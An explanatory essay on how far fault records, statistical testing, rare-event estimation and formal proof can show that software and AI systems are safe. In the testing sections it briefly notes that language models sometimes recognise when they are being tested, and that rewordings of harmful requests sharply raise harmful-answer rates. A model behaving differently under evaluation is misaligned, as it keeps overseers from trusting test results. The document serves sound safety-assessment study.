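Sometimes nobody can point to a specific defect. Suppose the assistant tends to agree with customers who are wrong about visa rules. No programmer told it to agree, no single training example is responsible, and rewarding polite answers seemed sensible. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error, so an analyst can still name one, such as the reward, the mix of examples, or the decision to let a language model give visa advice. That judgement about what to blame may be enough to assign responsibility or plan the next version, but it doesn't give an engineer something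 to repair.

### Three counts of faults

*Out of control* (2003), a booklet by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), contains a count of the causes of incidents involving control systems, which run machinery and industrial processes. According to the safety consultancy Adelard (2002), HSE analysed 34 incidents and sorted their primary causes by life-cycle phase.

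FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the incidents (about 15). Changes after commissioning, when the system was already in service, caused 20% (about 7). Design and implementation caused 15% (about 5), operation and maintenance another 15% (about 5), and installation and commissioning 6% (about 2).

The sample is so small that reassigning one incident changes the result by three percentage points. It is also old and probably not typical. HSE says the analysis has not changed since the first edition in 1995, though it considers the findings still valid. It wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using case studies in which obvious defects could have been prevented. Incidents with a clear and avoidable cause make good teaching material, so HSE was probably more likely to include them.

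Even in industrial equipment, which companies expect to run for years, a fifth of the incidents came from changes made after the system entered service. AI developers update their products far more often than companies change this kind of equipment.

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) counted faults found before use, during integration and system testing of the software for two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classed 87 of the errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each of these from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the error more likely.

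In about half the safety-related cases (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software contained the required function but performed it wrongly. The other faults were of three kinds:

- The software left out a required operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable.
- It used a wrong value for a condition or limit. Faults of this kind were especially dangerous, and 73% of them were safety-related.
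- It interacted wrongly with another part of the system.

Faults in the interaction between parts came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, for example between software developers and systems engineers. Other kinds of faults arose mainly because people had not recognised or understood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements involved a missing requirement. Lutz concluded that dangerous errors tended to start with inadequate requirements, while less dangerous ones more often started in the design phase.

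These figures are more favorable to testing than HSE's. Testers caught all 209 dangerous errors before the software was in use, including many that began with the requirements. When engineers run the whole system, they may see that it does the wrong thing even if it meets its written requirements.

Even so, Lutz wanted to know why so many dangerous errors had survived until such a late stage, and Lutz's six recommendations are mostly about earlier work. They include identifying hazards early in requirements analysis, encouraging informal communication across teams, and requiring the software to handle bad input and unexpected conditions.

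Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* provides a more recent count. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, 90% of them in aerospace, from mission archives, accident reports, books and other verifiable sources. They included a case if the software behaved unexpectedly, its developers might have written it differently with hindsight, and the result was a death, a lost mission, lost time or money, or a close call.

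The reviewers traced 58% of the incidents to the code or its logic, 16% to stored data that operators can configure, 15% to unexpected sensor readings, and 11% to commands from operators. But only 16% of the incidents were traditional programming errors, such as a mistyped keyword or two processes interfering with each other, and none came from a programming language, a compiler or an operating system. The reviewers thought additional code could have averted the problem in 40% of the incidents. So in most incidents the code did what its programmers intended, but they had misunderstood the situation or not foreseen it.

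Prokop points out that testers who work only from the requirements, or only from the existing code, will struggle to find what is missing from both. For example, when F-22 fighters first deployed overseas in 2007, their software could not handle crossing the international date line. Prokop thinks real requirements are seldom detailed enough to cover such a case, and suggests that a test under realistic flying conditions might have been a better way to find the fault. He therefore recommends both realistic tests and deliberately abnormal ones.

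Backup software may not help if its requirements have the same gap. Prokop cites an experiment in which several programs written from one specification failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Prokop argues that a backup should start from different requirements.

### Reading the counts

All three counts show that the specification is a major source of trouble, but they measure different things. The regulator chose one primary cause per incident, Lutz traced a chain of causes, and the NASA teams asked whether more code would have helped. Averaging the 44% and the 40% would therefore be a mistake.

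Some of the judgements could have gone the other way. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its software converted a number without protecting against overflow. The NASA reviewers decided that missing code was not the problem, although the missing protection would have been code. Lutz might have classified a similar fault as an omitted operation.

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary bugs matter. Leveson could not recall an accident caused by incorrectly implementing sound requirements. However, Prokop attributes about nine of 55 incidents to traditional programming errors, and HSE attributes 15% of the incidents it examined to design and implementation. Unless the requirements in all those cases were incomplete, ordinary bugs contribute to some accidents.

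Programming errors can account for a small share of accidents even when debugging removes most of them. Suppose a project starts with 1,000 coding faults and 50 specification faults, and testing removes 99% of the coding faults and 60% of the specification faults. That leaves 10 coding faults and 20 specification faults, so two-thirds of the remaining faults are in the specification, even though testing removed 990 coding faults. Accident records show only the faults that got past the tests, so the better the tests are at catching one kind of fault, the rarer that kind will be in the records.

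Lutz's sample leaves out any fault that the spacecraft tests failed to expose. The NASA and HSE samples leave out faults that never caused an incident, and the NASA sample also leaves out incidents without credible documentation. None of the three includes the number of comparable systems that ran safely, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that a given system will fail. All three cover systems that engineers designed by hand, and none has a separate class for a model that has learned the wrong thing.

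Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, tried to classify the causes of AI failures, as the aerospace researchers did for spacecraft. AI has no equivalent of aviation's long history of mandatory incident reports that analyze what went wrong, so they worked from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly press reports. Expert annotators recorded each system's goal, the technology it used and the likely technical cause of the failure.

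Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Journalists reported that the company had recently switched to neural networks and that the many dialects of Arabic make machine translation difficult. The annotators inferred from this and similar incidents that limited training data was a possible cause. That is a sensible guess, but only Facebook's engineers could have checked it against the data and the model.

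Pittaras and McGregor say that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident, and they ask annotators to mark each label as "known" or "potential". When roughly the first 12% of the database had been labeled, about half the labels were "known". These labels cover goals and technologies as well as causes. A system's goal is nearly always known, so the share of causes labeled "known" is probably well below half.

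## How much safety a test can demonstrate

Nobody can work out from records of past faults how likely a particular system is to fail. Tests of the system itself are a better guide, but around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that testing can show the presence of bugs, never their absence. This is true of any program with more possible inputs than anyone can try. Still, a million requests handled without a mistake are stronger evidence of reliability than ten, and engineers can use statistics to calculate how much stronger.

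### What a clean test allows

Suppose that a system fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p. It handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without failures takes remarkable luck. Statisticians often draw the line at luck of one in twenty and solve for the failure rate that would require it:

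(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run would happen less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both versions for engineers who assess safety functions. To claim less than one failure in 10,000 demands, an engineer needs 30,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 46,000 for 99%. A single failure during the test raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n.

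Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test conversations with a new chatbot and finds no dangerous answer. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If the public then holds a billion conversations a day with the chatbot, it could give up to 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't tell from the test. To lower the limit to one dangerous answer a day, the developer would need three billion test conversations without a dangerous answer. That equals three days of the product's entire traffic, and a person or program would have to check every answer.

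The scale in this example is realistic, because people already query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026).

### Targets for aircraft

Aircraft engineers met the same problem decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. At that rate, the system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, which is more than a million years, so testers running one copy would have to wait about that long to see a single failure.

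Running 10,000 copies side by side shortens the wait for one failure to 114 years. But fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and with ten the wait is more than 100,000 years. One failure is also a very poor basis for an estimate. By the 3/n rule, a test would have to run three times as long without a failure to give 95% confidence.

### Counting on repairs

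Those figures apply to a finished program, but developers repair a program while they test it. A reliability growth model takes the repairs into account. Engineers record how long the program runs before it fails, fix the fault and repeat. If the times between failures lengthen in a regular way, the engineers fit a curve to them and extend it to predict how reliable the latest version is.

Butler and Finelli tried this on a program called A1, using data from an earlier experiment. A1 failed on 98% of its inputs after one bug was removed, and on fewer than one in a thousand after six were removed. On the line they fitted, each repair cuts the failure probability by about three quarters.

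They then supposed that the program has to respond ten times a second, as flight controls do. A ten-hour mission contains 360,000 inputs, so a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per mission means a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line reaches that target once engineers have removed 23 bugs.

| Stage of program A1 | Failure probability per input | Average wait for a failure |
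|---|---|---|
| 1 bug removed | 0.98 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 bugs removed | 0.0026 | 38 seconds |
| 6 bugs removed | 0.00077 | About 2 minutes |
| 17th bug (predicted) | 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 70 years |
| 23rd bug (predicted) | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About 340,000 years |

Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

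The extrapolation is shaky because it extends a line through six points across another eleven powers of ten. The actual improvement was also uneven, since the third repair cut the failure rate about fortyfold and the fourth by only a fifth. But even if the line holds perfectly, as Butler and Finelli assume for the sake of argument, testing takes far too long.

Progress slows like this because testers first find the faults that cause failures most often. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that the remaining faults are harder to find and that removing each one improves the program less. In one command and control system, testers had run the software for 6,380 seconds by the 40th failure, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, they had run it for almost 12 times as long, but the estimated mean time had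 grown less than fourfold.

In 1984, E. N. Adams published data on faults in large IBM systems. In each of nine products, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, each causing a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. A test on one machine will find such a fault only by luck. But if 5,000 customers run the product, each of these faults will cause a failure somewhere about once a year.

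Most growth models assume that every repair works, but Littlewood notes that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. For safety-critical software, he considers it prudent to treat the repaired program as new and count only the time it has run without failure since the last repair. An AI developer who followed this rule would have to restart the count after every round of retraining.

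Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another t hours without failing. This result assumes that engineers start with no reason to think one failure rate more likely than another. The chance of running another s hours without failing is then t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t.

By the same reasoning, the invented chatbot's 100,000 test conversations without a failure give it an even chance of completing the next 100,000 without one. At a billion conversations a day, that takes less than nine seconds. Its chance of completing the whole first day without a failure is about one in 10,000.

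### The conditions behind the numbers

These calculations depend on conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood set out. The test inputs must follow the operational profile, and each trial must be independent of the others. The judge must catch every failure and raise no false alarms. The probability of failure must also stay constant, so the system must not behave differently after the test.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in the test and in later use must have the same distribution, not just a similar one. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. The mode is switched on by a combination of inputs that never appears in the software's operating history. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail repeatedly, even though it never failed in earlier use on inputs that were otherwise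 the same.

Language models can be just as sensitive to their inputs. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. They asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. For one rewording with the same meaning, the estimate was about one in five. That was the worst of the 25, but a developer can't know which wording the public will choose. The public's questions also change with the news, and some users look for wordings that cause failures.

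Independent trials are easier to arrange for some AI products than for others. Ladkin and Littlewood allow a program to have a memory as long as it returns to a fixed starting state. Everything between two resets counts as one input. A chatbot that forgets each conversation could qualify, with each conversation as one trial. An assistant that keeps notes about its user for six months is much harder to test, because one trial lasts six months.

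A judge that misses failures makes the limit too low. If it misses half of them at random, the correct limit after n apparently clean tests is 6/n instead of 3/n. The error is worse if the judge always misses one kind of failure, such as a subtly wrong drug dose, because no number of tests then sets a limit on how often that kind occurs. Developers often use another language model as the judge because people can't read millions of answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

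The last condition fails whenever a developer updates the model after testing it. It may also fail without an update, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

Some dependencies are hard to foresee. The developer of one moderately critical application assured assessors that the software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

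### Where testing is enough

Many systems don't need a failure rate of one in a billion. The software that protects the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers state its target as a probability of failure each time the plant needs it. The original target was one in 10,000, but experts decided that the available evidence supported only one in 1,000. Engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant, which has a simpler hard-wired system to back up the software, and found that one in 1,000 was acceptable. To be 99% confident that the software meets that figure, testers need to run about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in 10,000 they need about 46,000, and engineers ran a test of that size after the software was licensed.

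The travel agency's refund assistant is a similar case. If the payment system caps every refund at €100, the agency might accept one wrong refund in 1,000 conversations. It could support a claim that the assistant meets that limit with 3,000 test conversations containing no wrong refunds, provided they resemble real customer conversations and somebody checks the answers against the fare rules.

Systems that make decisions rarely are also easier to test, because testers can skip the time between decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would need to reach the aircraft target if each trial took a tenth of a second. A system that responds ten times a second would need over a million years of testing. One that responds once an hour would need about 32 years, and one that responds once a month would need 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer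 over each decision, and that checking the answers may take longer still.

AI developers can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, so cost limits their testing more than time does. If running and judging one conversation cost a cent, three billion conversations would cost $30 million. A wealthy company could afford that once, but hardly after every update.

Engineers can also combine test results with other evidence, such as how carefully the developers worked and the results of automated code analysis. At Sizewell, experts used their judgement to weigh this evidence. Littlewood finds this reasonable but hard to do rigorously, since nobody knows how much the different kinds of evidence overlap. Good development practice is weak evidence because, at best, it indicates how reliable such software is on average, and a particular product may be worse than average.

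The other evidence would also have to be very strong. Suppose engineers have tested a system for 10,000 hours and want even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failing. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, the test would contribute almost nothing, and everything else the engineers know would have to be worth almost a billion hours of failure-free operation.

These are limits on what engineers can demonstrate before release. Littlewood points out that some systems have achieved very high reliability. The service records of recent airliners confirmed their engineers' claims, he notes, but equally competent engineers were wrong about Ariane 5.

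Researchers have started to adapt these methods to machine learning. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues estimated how often a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, will misclassify an input from real use. They combined the operational profile with evidence of how the classifier performs on slightly altered inputs, and tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles. They wrote that testing machine-learning components against an operational profile was still at an early stage.

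### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A model that passes a short test may still have many rare failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model that Meta had trained to refuse such requests. When they took only the model's most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

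In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to forecast such failures from small tests. They estimated the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. A larger set of queries will probably include one with a higher probability. They found that the highest probability grows in a regular way with the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger sets.

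Forecasts of misuse that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful as a warning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The forecasts were also checked at no more than 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 100,000 test conversations to a billion is a 10,000-fold jump. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, the condition that chatbots break most easily.

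Another approach, called importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate to account for that. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. Suppose the altered model gives a certain answer once in ten tries, and the original would give it once in 100,000. Each time that answer appears, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Plain sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples to do the same. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

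In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues went much further by retraining the altered model's weights, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events in which particular words or word fragments appeared, with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. In the smaller of their two models, 95% of repeated estimates for events this rare typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

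That nearly reaches the aircraft target, but under favourable conditions. The larger model had only about 2.6 billion weights, and each estimate concerned a single fixed prompt. Someone also had to define the failure beforehand, precisely enough for a program to detect it. If the altered model learns one easy route to the failure and misses the others, the estimate will usually be too low. By contrast, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one existing type of estimate tends to overstate how common rare events are.

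Outsiders can study commercial models using only the models' answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, look for more prompts near these, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers.

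Their prompts come from a mathematical procedure that strings word fragments together, not from users, and they warn against treating the results as real-world failure rates. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses conversations much closer to real ones, but Eshra and colleagues note that its estimates become less precise when failures are very rare.

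## What mathematical proof can and cannot guarantee

In formal verification, engineers state a property mathematically and prove that it holds for every input in a specified range, just as one can prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number without trying every pair. This avoids the limits of sampling because the proof doesn't depend on running the system on chosen inputs.

Suppose the travel agency uses a tiny neural network to decide how much of a claim to refund automatically, and wants proof that it never pays more than €100. The network takes the size of the claim, x, and has two units. Each is a ReLU, a common kind of unit that passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. The refund y is the output of one unit minus the output of the other:

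y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 100)

Claims can be any amount from zero to €1,000, and two cases cover them all:

- If x is at most 100, the second unit gives zero, so y = x, which is at most 100.
- If x is more than 100, both units are active, so y = x − (x − 100) = 100.

That completes the proof. Suppose training had instead multiplied the second unit's output by 0.98 rather than 1. For claims above €100, the refund would be 0.02x + 98, so a €1,000 claim would get €118. The proof would fail, but the attempt would produce a counterexample that engineers could check by running the network. A tester who tried only claims up to €100 would have missed the error.

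Even the successful proof covers only the cap. The network could pay €100 to a customer who is owed nothing, and the proof would still be valid.

Larger networks have far too many cases to check one by one. Each ReLU is either active or not, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification tools therefore calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and calculates new limits for each.

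### Proof in ordinary software

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a proof that about 8,700 lines of its C code behave exactly as an abstract specification describes. It follows that the kernel never crashes and never writes past the end of a block of memory, a frequent cause of security holes. The proof took about 20 person-years, during which the team found well over 100 faults in the C code that earlier testing had missed.

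Klein and colleagues stated that they had assumed the compiler translates the C code correctly, several hundred lines of hand-written assembly code and the start-up code are right, and the hardware works as described. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the machine code itself. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the machines. In one such attack, a program accesses a row of memory so often that bits in the neighbouring rows change.

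CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the code it produces behaves like the program it was given. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool wrote random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results, so they didn't need to know the right answer beforehand. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

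CompCert had bugs too, but in parts the proof didn't cover. Some were in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. Another came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid only for the processor as described, so when a program needed a lot of memory for its variables, CompCert could still produce an instruction that the real processor doesn't have.

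By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study for which the tool could no longer find wrongly translated programs, even after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that proof removes faults where it applies. Testing then serves a different purpose, because a test on real equipment can expose a false assumption on which the proof depends.

### From 300 units to 138 million weights

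In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied mathematical proof to realistic neural networks, using a tool called Reluplex. They worked on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, to advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers about the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as a left turn or "clear of conflict".

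Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved many of the properties, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on a few. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the running times ranged from seconds to days. The competition still includes these tasks, but now gives each tool less than two minutes per task.

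*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of tasks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the tasks in the main track (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, although the competing teams chose those tasks by vote.

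Four of the sets show the range:

| Task | Weights in each network | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for every position and speed in a given range |
| Chatbot filter | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same label |
| Small-image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 of the brightness range in every pixel value |
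| Photo classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel value to all 150,528 |

The photo classifier has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network. The competition uses it to test the tools, which may not be able to prove all 18 of its properties. These properties are also of a different kind. Engineers can describe a dangerous situation for ACAS Xu directly, since the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a dog. The tools therefore start from one photograph with a known label and prove, for that photograph only, that small changes don't change the label.

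Proofs of this kind are also hard to get for accurate networks. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition used image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On one standard image collection, the best of them classified 85% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% that the answer was correct and would stay the same under very small changes to the image. When the permitted changes were four times as large, a similar network classified 58% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

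The verification tools have bugs as well. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result from the competition's winner, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from a newcomer whose developer had introduced a bug at the last minute. Organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, so they include some tasks with known answers to catch false claims of proof. They eventually want every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

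Proofs can also fail because of rounding. Many verification tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real networks round at every step. A network may therefore give a different answer from the one in the proof when an input is close to the boundary between two answers.

### Scale and the meaning of harm

Modern language models are transformers, but the transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many weights. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, add that verifying deep networks is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Better tools and faster chips will increase the size of network that can be verified, as they have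 since 2017, but modern language models are still far larger.

Even with a fast enough tool, someone would still have to specify a property to prove. The chatbot filter in the table is a small example of this difficulty. Its designers wanted a network that reliably recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, because EU law requires an honest answer. They reworded each example question in many ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then used the tools to try to prove that the filter gives the same label throughout the smallest box containing all versions of a question.

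The proof covers infinitely many points in that box, but users type sentences, which a language model converts into numbers. If someone words the question so that it lands outside the box, the proof doesn't apply. The proof also relies on the language model, which is far larger than the filter and which nobody has verified.

Recognising one question is also much easier than avoiding harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person and the world, so a proof would need a detailed model of both. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs from its weights. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

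Philosophers haven't settled how to define harm either. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a formal definition and describes the existing literature as a mess. Its example is a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. The chain of causes is fairly simple to write down, but it is much less clear whether the car harmed Bob, since that may depend on what would have happened to him otherwise.

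### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that no amount of further work will solve this problem. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that a complete specification is impossible for any system where harm is defined outside the specification. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, states the claim as an inequality. If O is whether something is really harmful and S is the specification, then

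I(O; S) < H(O)

H(O) is the entropy of O, which measures in bits how uncertain the answer is before anyone consults the specification. I(O; S) is the mutual information, or how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that some uncertainty always remains, however much data the developers have.

The mathematics supports less than this. By a standard result, I(O; S) can't be greater than H(O), but the two can be equal. They are equal if the specification gives the right verdict in every case, because then no uncertainty remains, wherever the idea of harm came from. Young rules out equality by assuming that harm is external to the specification in a sense strong enough to guarantee a gap, so the assumption largely contains the conclusion. The assumption is plausible because, as Young points out, doctors have tried for thousands of years to define harm in medicine and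 haven't finished. But that is evidence from experience, and stating it as a theorem doesn't make it stronger.

An incomplete specification can also be safe. Suppose an AI system has 100 possible actions, all equally likely to come up, and 10 of them are harmful. Compare two specifications:

- **The cautious one** forbids 30 actions, including all 10 harmful ones. It captures only 41% of the information about harm, because it doesn't separate the harmful actions from the 20 harmless ones it also forbids.
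- **The precise one** forbids nine of the harmful actions and nothing else. It captures 83% of the information but permits one harmful action.

Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned with human values. The precise specification scores twice as high, but only the cautious one prevents all the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that incompleteness alone doesn't make a specification unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. However, the cautious specification makes the system less useful, and somebody has to know that all 10 harmful actions are among the 30, which is very hard to know about a system that can write anything.

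Young's other theoretical result concerns an AI system that checks whether it has understood its instructions. Young proves that a simplified version of this problem is NP-complete and concludes that no practical system can check itself fully. But a fast method can still often work on an NP-complete problem, even though none always works. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, for example, and tools now settle most of the competition's tasks.

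Young suggests a physical remedy. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the software is doing, and hardware could similarly limit a robot's speed, force and reach. Engineers can specify these limits without defining harm, which suggests that even an incomplete specification can be useful.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof to AI systems that act in the world. They argue that tests can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, and they note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. They call their alternative guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

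- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a self-driving car, the world model would include the other vehicles, the weather and the people on the road. The specification would be a ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller core of rules that a backup system obeys when conditions fall outside the model. Engineers can require that the car as a whole not hit anyone, without having to define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian.

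An estimate of the probability of harm also meets the definition if it becomes accurate with enough computation, though this is a weaker guarantee than a proof. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) takes this approach. It treats harm as a yes-or-no event and studies how to limit its probability when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error rate of one in a million per step and ten steps a second, the bound for a full day is only 42%. Calculating it also requires knowing ε, which brings back the problem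 of estimating rare failures.

They also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system may need an accurate model of only one weak point to cause damage, while ruling out damage requires a model of every route to it. And if the accurate model is inside another neural network, people can't inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem for human behaviour, and suggest proving that the system is safe whatever people do within a broad set of possibilities, though the broader the set, the less the system may be allowed to do.

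They answer the objection that nobody can specify harm by arguing that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the system's goals. They recommend cautious specifications, which are sufficient for safety without covering everything people care about, and they expect AI to help draft and criticise them. They concede that a rough substitute for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a powerful system optimises against it. Their argument about other approaches is a good reply to anyone who prefers a different formal method, but it doesn't show that harm can be specified.

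Critics also ask why, if such proofs are practical, nobody has them for simpler machines. DNA synthesisers come with no proof that they can't make smallpox, and drones with no proof that they can't injure people, although both proofs would be very valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues list a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens as one of the easy early projects, but in 2024 it was still a proposal. They acknowledge that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is poisonous to people, so even this project depends on biological data that may be incomplete.

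### When AI writes the proof

Cost used to be the main reason for not verifying ordinary software, and AI is reducing it. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a largely automatic prover, but on only 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. On the easier task of writing a proof for an existing program, the best score in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

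When a model writes a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification, people don't have to trust the model. A small checker goes through the proof line by line and rejects any wrong step, whoever wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to read in full.

A proof can't guarantee that the specification is right. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program whose only requirement is that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a model could prove that it does. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues asked models to write the specifications as well. Even the best model got the specification right, neither too loose nor too strict, only about half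 the time.

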